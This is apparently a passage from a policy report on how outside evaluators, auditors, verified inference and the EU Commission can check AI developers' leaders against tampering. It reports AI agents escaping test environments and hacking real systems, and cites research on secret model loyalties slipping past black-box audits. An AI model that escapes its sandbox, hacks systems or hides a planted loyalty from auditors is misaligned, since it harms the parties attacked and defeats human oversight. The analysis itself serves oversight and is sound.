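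At WorldCom, the accountants objected to the false entries and then made them. An AI researcher who fears dismissal could do the same, even with a formal veto under the company's rules. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

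### Cost, speed and accountability

Rules strict enough to bind a chief executive would also slow down honest work. Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. It also warns that a power-seeking leader could more easily remove needlessly burdensome rules by pointing to the burden. If 100 training experiments each waited half a day for signatures, one after another, the delays would total 50 days. Requiring signatures only for the five largest would reduce this to two and a half days, but someone would then have to check that nobody had split a large experiment into small ones.

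Delay matters most in an emergency. If a deployed model starts attacking other companies' systems, a chief executive should not have to find a co-signer before switching it off. A company can let any one of several people stop a model while requiring more than one to release it, change its training or restore its access. A shutdown can do harm, for instance to a hospital that relies on the model, but it is usually easier to reverse than a theft of the weights or a compromised release.

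A chief executive might also object on grounds of accountability. The board and shareholders hold the chief executive responsible for the company's results, which seems unfair if subordinates can block decisions. Approvers whom nobody could dismiss would answer to no one and might pursue their own views of what the company should do. This is a good reason not to give safety staff a veto over the whole business.

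The objection is much weaker when the rule covers only a short list of acts that no honest executive needs to do alone, such as deleting security logs, using an unrestricted model without monitoring, or changing a model's loyalties. If the approvers answer to the board, the rule can even make the chief executive more accountable. Forethought similarly proposes that AI systems in private companies should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders.

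A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought suggests that they could still prevent most attempts to seize power, because many of the people who might try are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to succeed. A chief executive who might be tempted to misuse an unmonitored model may never try if getting one meant first abolishing a signature rule, replacing the head of security and explaining both to the board.

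Nobody knows what share of such leaders would be opportunists, so "the majority" is a guess. The argument is still plausible, because a safeguard can force a leader to take a deliberate step that others may notice. It is weakest in a crisis, such as a war or a race with a rival, when a leader has an excuse for removing controls and others have less time to question it.

Deterrence also depends on whether anyone outside the leadership would learn that a safeguard had been removed. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. In July 2026, it disclosed in that record that it would share completely unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all its regular-clearance staff. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely, and outsiders could judge that explanation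 because the change was public. They would get no such notice if an executive obtained a private exemption from the software that controls access to the weights.

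## Outside auditors, evaluators and regulators as a check on AI developers

An executive might find it harder to keep such an exemption private if someone from outside the company worked beside its engineers and could read the same records. By December 2026, several AI developers had agreed to admit outside examiners, and the European Union had legal powers to examine their models. Here, an outside party is an approver or examiner whom the company's leadership cannot instruct or dismiss. Some of the people now examining AI companies only partly fit that definition, because the companies invited them and can ask them to leave.

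### To see, to publish, to delay and to forbid

An outside party may have up to four powers: to access the company's models, records and staff, to publish what it finds, to temporarily delay an action such as a release, and to forbid the action.

An examiner who can inspect but not publish may discover tampering and have nobody to tell except the leaders who ordered it. Publishing alerts the board, customers and prosecutors, but may come too late to prevent an irreversible act. The power to delay the act gives those people time to respond, and the power to forbid it works even if none of them responds. The British officers who held keys to the Thor missiles could forbid a launch. The outsiders at the internet's root key ceremony can observe it, publish what they see and withhold their keys, although ICANN can eventually replace them.

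A regulator's other powers depend on its power to inspect the company's work for itself. A regulator who can forbid a release but sees only what the company chooses to show will probably approve a compromised model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the dangers of its models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of that part of the report on October 20.

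Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

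Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned METR's opinion but could not check it against the examples.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, because they may soften a criticism to get it published. This review is blunt, which suggests that METR did not soften it much. But METR could not block or delay any model, and Anthropic could have ignored the review with no consequence except to its reputation.

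METR had much better access for its next review, published on November 5. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed such thresholds.

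According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where they had to take METR's word.

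Outside reviewers' criticism can have some effect even when they can't compel a developer to act. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed with its conclusion about automated research, but found the evidence inadequate. METR then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. But revising a document is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing a model, so this is weak evidence that a critical review could stop a release.

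### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

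Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and with the consulting company Accenture.

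Previously, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound. The argument applies even more strongly to deliberate tampering. A leader could show testers one model and release another, and evaluators who follow the model through training are more likely to notice the switch.

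According to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto the embedded team's conclusions but can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. It also holds that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. METR has mostly relied on donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It can therefore offend a developer at less financial risk than an auditor who depends on fees.

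Anthropic chose METR and controls the building, the accounts and the network. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. If Anthropic revoked METR's access, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass a company that had promoted the arrangement. A leader who expected the evaluators to uncover a secret loyalty would probably accept that embarrassment.

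### Auditors under the White House accord

Amodei's promise applied to one company, but on September 29, 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic, one of the signatories, the accord's voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The White House then set deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

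An auditor hired in December will therefore start work before there is a common standard to audit against. Until there is one, each auditor and client may have to agree on what to examine. The companies hire the auditors and presumably pay them, so a company could prefer an auditor who asks for little. A company that refuses to be audited would be breaking a promise to the president but not the law, so the government would have to rely on political pressure.

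At xAI, for instance, an auditor could check whether a second employee had reviewed every change to Grok's instructions. That would be a useful check on staff, but if Elon Musk ordered a change and two engineers approved it, the auditor might record that the control had worked. To restrain Musk, the auditor would have to examine who ordered the change and why, and report the findings to someone other than him.

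AI companies could reduce the conflict of interest by letting independent directors choose their safety auditors, as American law has required for financial auditors since the WorldCom fraud. This wouldn't help much at a company whose leader also controls the board.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's invitation, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

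The Commission normally begins by asking for documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can examine the model itself. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts. The Commission chooses these experts, and the developer cannot replace them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. If the examination reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge the decision in court.

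Among these arrangements, the Commission's powers come closest to a power to forbid, but they usually apply late because developers do not need its permission to release a model. A compromised model could be in use for months before an investigation ended. The Commission also cannot keep a model off the market elsewhere in the world.

It is also unclear how far the law applies inside a laboratory. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model that a company's leaders kept for their own use.

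Other government examiners depend more on cooperation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart has relied on voluntary testing agreements.

| Examiner | What it may see | What it may publish | Power to delay or forbid | Who chooses and pays | If the company refuses |
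|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review | Internal risk report | Its review, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions | None | Anthropic agreed to METR, which relies mostly on donations | No legal penalty |
| METR's embedded team | Much of what employees see | Its conclusions, with some redactions | None | As above | METR can tell the public |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet standardized | Not yet standardized | None announced | The company hires them and presumably pays | A broken promise, with no legal penalty |
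| European Commission | Documents, models and code | Findings, within confidentiality rules | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | The Commission, from public money | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Whether outsiders could detect tampering ordered from the top

Outside evaluators have so far looked mainly for misbehavior by AI systems rather than by executives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without authorization. An agent might hide its actions from the company, but it does not normally decide which records the evaluators receive or which staff they meet. A chief executive who ordered tampering could influence both. Anthropic does argue separately in its August report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which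 gives reviewers a specific claim to test.

Questioning the finished model is unlikely to be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who only questioned the model seldom detected a secret loyalty, though they did better when they knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data found the harmful examples more reliably, but it raised more false alarms when those examples were rare.

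Auditors worried about a company's leadership at least have a short list of people a model might serve, starting with the chief executive. They could test the model for loyalty to each person, although a careful plotter might choose a less obvious beneficiary. The study also suggests that auditors need to see the training data, which developers guard closely. Even if developers agreed to share it, a leader could give auditors a clean copy and train the model on an altered one.

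A gap in the records can also arise by accident. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real systems. It disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, company staff found a batch the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

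Preparing evidence for an outsider evidently helped Anthropic find its own mistake. But METR had not known about the missing batch and depended on Anthropic's staff to find it. A leader who wanted to hide something would leave it out of the evidence. Evaluators who can search the company's systems themselves are harder to deceive this way, provided the leader cannot create a private area that the search does not cover.

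Embedded evaluators also give employees someone to report concerns to. Suppose having an evaluator in the office doubled each person's yearly chance of reporting a secret loyalty, from the 5% in the earlier example to 10%. If 20 people knew about the loyalty, the chance that at least one would report it within a year would rise from 64% to 88%. If only two people knew, the chance would rise from 10% to 19%. The evaluators would therefore help least in a heavily automated company, where a leader needs few accomplices.

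Employees must also feel safe talking to outside evaluators, and the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI may have made that harder. A written right to give evaluators any information relevant to safety would help, as long as someone outside the leadership decides whether an employee has abused that right.

### What fingerprints and verified inference can prove

An evaluator could examine an honest model in March and not know whether customers were still using it in June. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights solves part of this problem, but the evaluator still has to connect that fingerprint to the answers customers receive. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and Anthropic has made "provable inference" one of its long-term security projects.

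One simple method is to repeat some of the work. The company keeps a sealed record of every request and answer. The evaluator then picks requests at random, runs them through the approved weights on a trusted computer and compares the answers. The company must seal the record before it learns which requests the evaluator has picked, or it could replace suspicious answers. The evaluator also has to tolerate small differences, because computers may round numbers differently.

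If the company used another model for 1% of its answers, a random check of 500 answers would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one from that model. But if it used the other model only for one government ministry, which sends one in every 100,000 requests, the same check would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The evaluator would have to sample sensitive customers separately, and so would need to know who they were.

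A successful check is good evidence that particular weights produced the sampled answers. If the sealed record includes the system prompt, the check can also reveal edits like those made to Grok's. Neither a successful check nor a matching fingerprint rules out a secret loyalty that entered during training. The check also covers only computers that the company has declared, so its leaders could use an unrestricted copy elsewhere without affecting any public answers.

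In principle, a similar method could cover training. The company would give the evaluator fingerprints of its training data and code, and save copies of the model at regular intervals. The evaluator would pick a few of these intervals at random and repeat the training for each. If the results matched, the company had probably used the data it declared. This check would make it much harder for the company to show the auditors a clean copy. Repeating even 1% of a $500 million training run would cost about $5 million. Someone would also still have to read the data, which might not reveal every problem. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which models acquired traits from examples that looked harmless.

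### Leaks, delays, money and government power

Outsiders with enough access to detect tampering also have enough to do damage. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, list seven security risks of outside access. An attacker could steal the model, alter it, get past its safeguards, or use what evaluators learn to reproduce its abilities. Evaluators could expose secrets by accident, have their passwords stolen, or keep access after their work ends. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in emphasizing these risks, but the examples are realistic.

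METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case.

Developers can treat evaluators like other insiders, giving them temporary access and requiring a second person's approval for the most sensitive files. Having evaluators work on company equipment also leaves less material on their own systems. But it may let the company record everything they look up, and a leader who could read that record would know when they were close to finding something the leader wanted to hide. The company's leadership should therefore not control access to that record.

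Secrecy also makes the evaluators harder to judge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise, Cotra explains, outsiders cannot easily tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Anthropic's redactions in November left readers with this difficulty. One compromise would be to give the unredacted evidence to a second examiner, not chosen by the company, who would say publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

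The objection that checks slow work down is weaker for most present arrangements, because examiners who can only see and publish need not delay anything. If an evaluator could instead hold each release for 14 days, and a company made six releases a year, the holds could total 84 days. Embedded evaluators could shorten the holds by starting their work during training. The law could also make each hold expire unless a regulator or court extended it, so that an evaluator could not block a model indefinitely. The rule would have to cover every large developer, or the delay would mostly benefit the companies that avoided it.

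Evaluators' dependence on developers is a more serious problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some laboratory staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task. However, METR bluntly criticized Anthropic's evidence in October, and its staff found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI during three-week tests. That is good evidence of METR's honesty, but Anthropic could choose a more lenient evaluator next year.

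A bank cannot replace its government supervisor in this way, so Amodei's comparison with banking is too generous. To bring AI oversight closer to bank supervision, a public body could assign each developer an evaluator from an approved list and pay for the work with a levy on the whole industry. A company's leader could then no longer search for a compliant evaluator. There may not yet be enough qualified people to fill such a list. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

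Giving these powers to a government creates a different danger, because officials who can forbid a release could threaten to do so unless the company built a model loyal to them or gave their agencies a version without safeguards. Under the White House accord, the companies made their promises to a president, who might himself want obedient AI.

Anthropic has called for government oversight that grows with the danger and might eventually resemble the regulation of nuclear energy or finance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's leaked draft of a US federal bill appeared to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. A high bar would protect developers from a vindictive president, but it would equally protect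 a chief executive who had tampered with a model.

Dividing the powers would reduce both dangers. An evaluator could look for evidence and publish it, a regulator could order a short delay, and a court could decide whether to extend the delay. The law could let officials block a model without letting them dictate whom it serves. Involving more than one government also helps, as it did with the Thor missiles. The European Commission can keep a model out of Europe even if the White House approves of it, though a company willing to give up the European market could still release it elsewhere.
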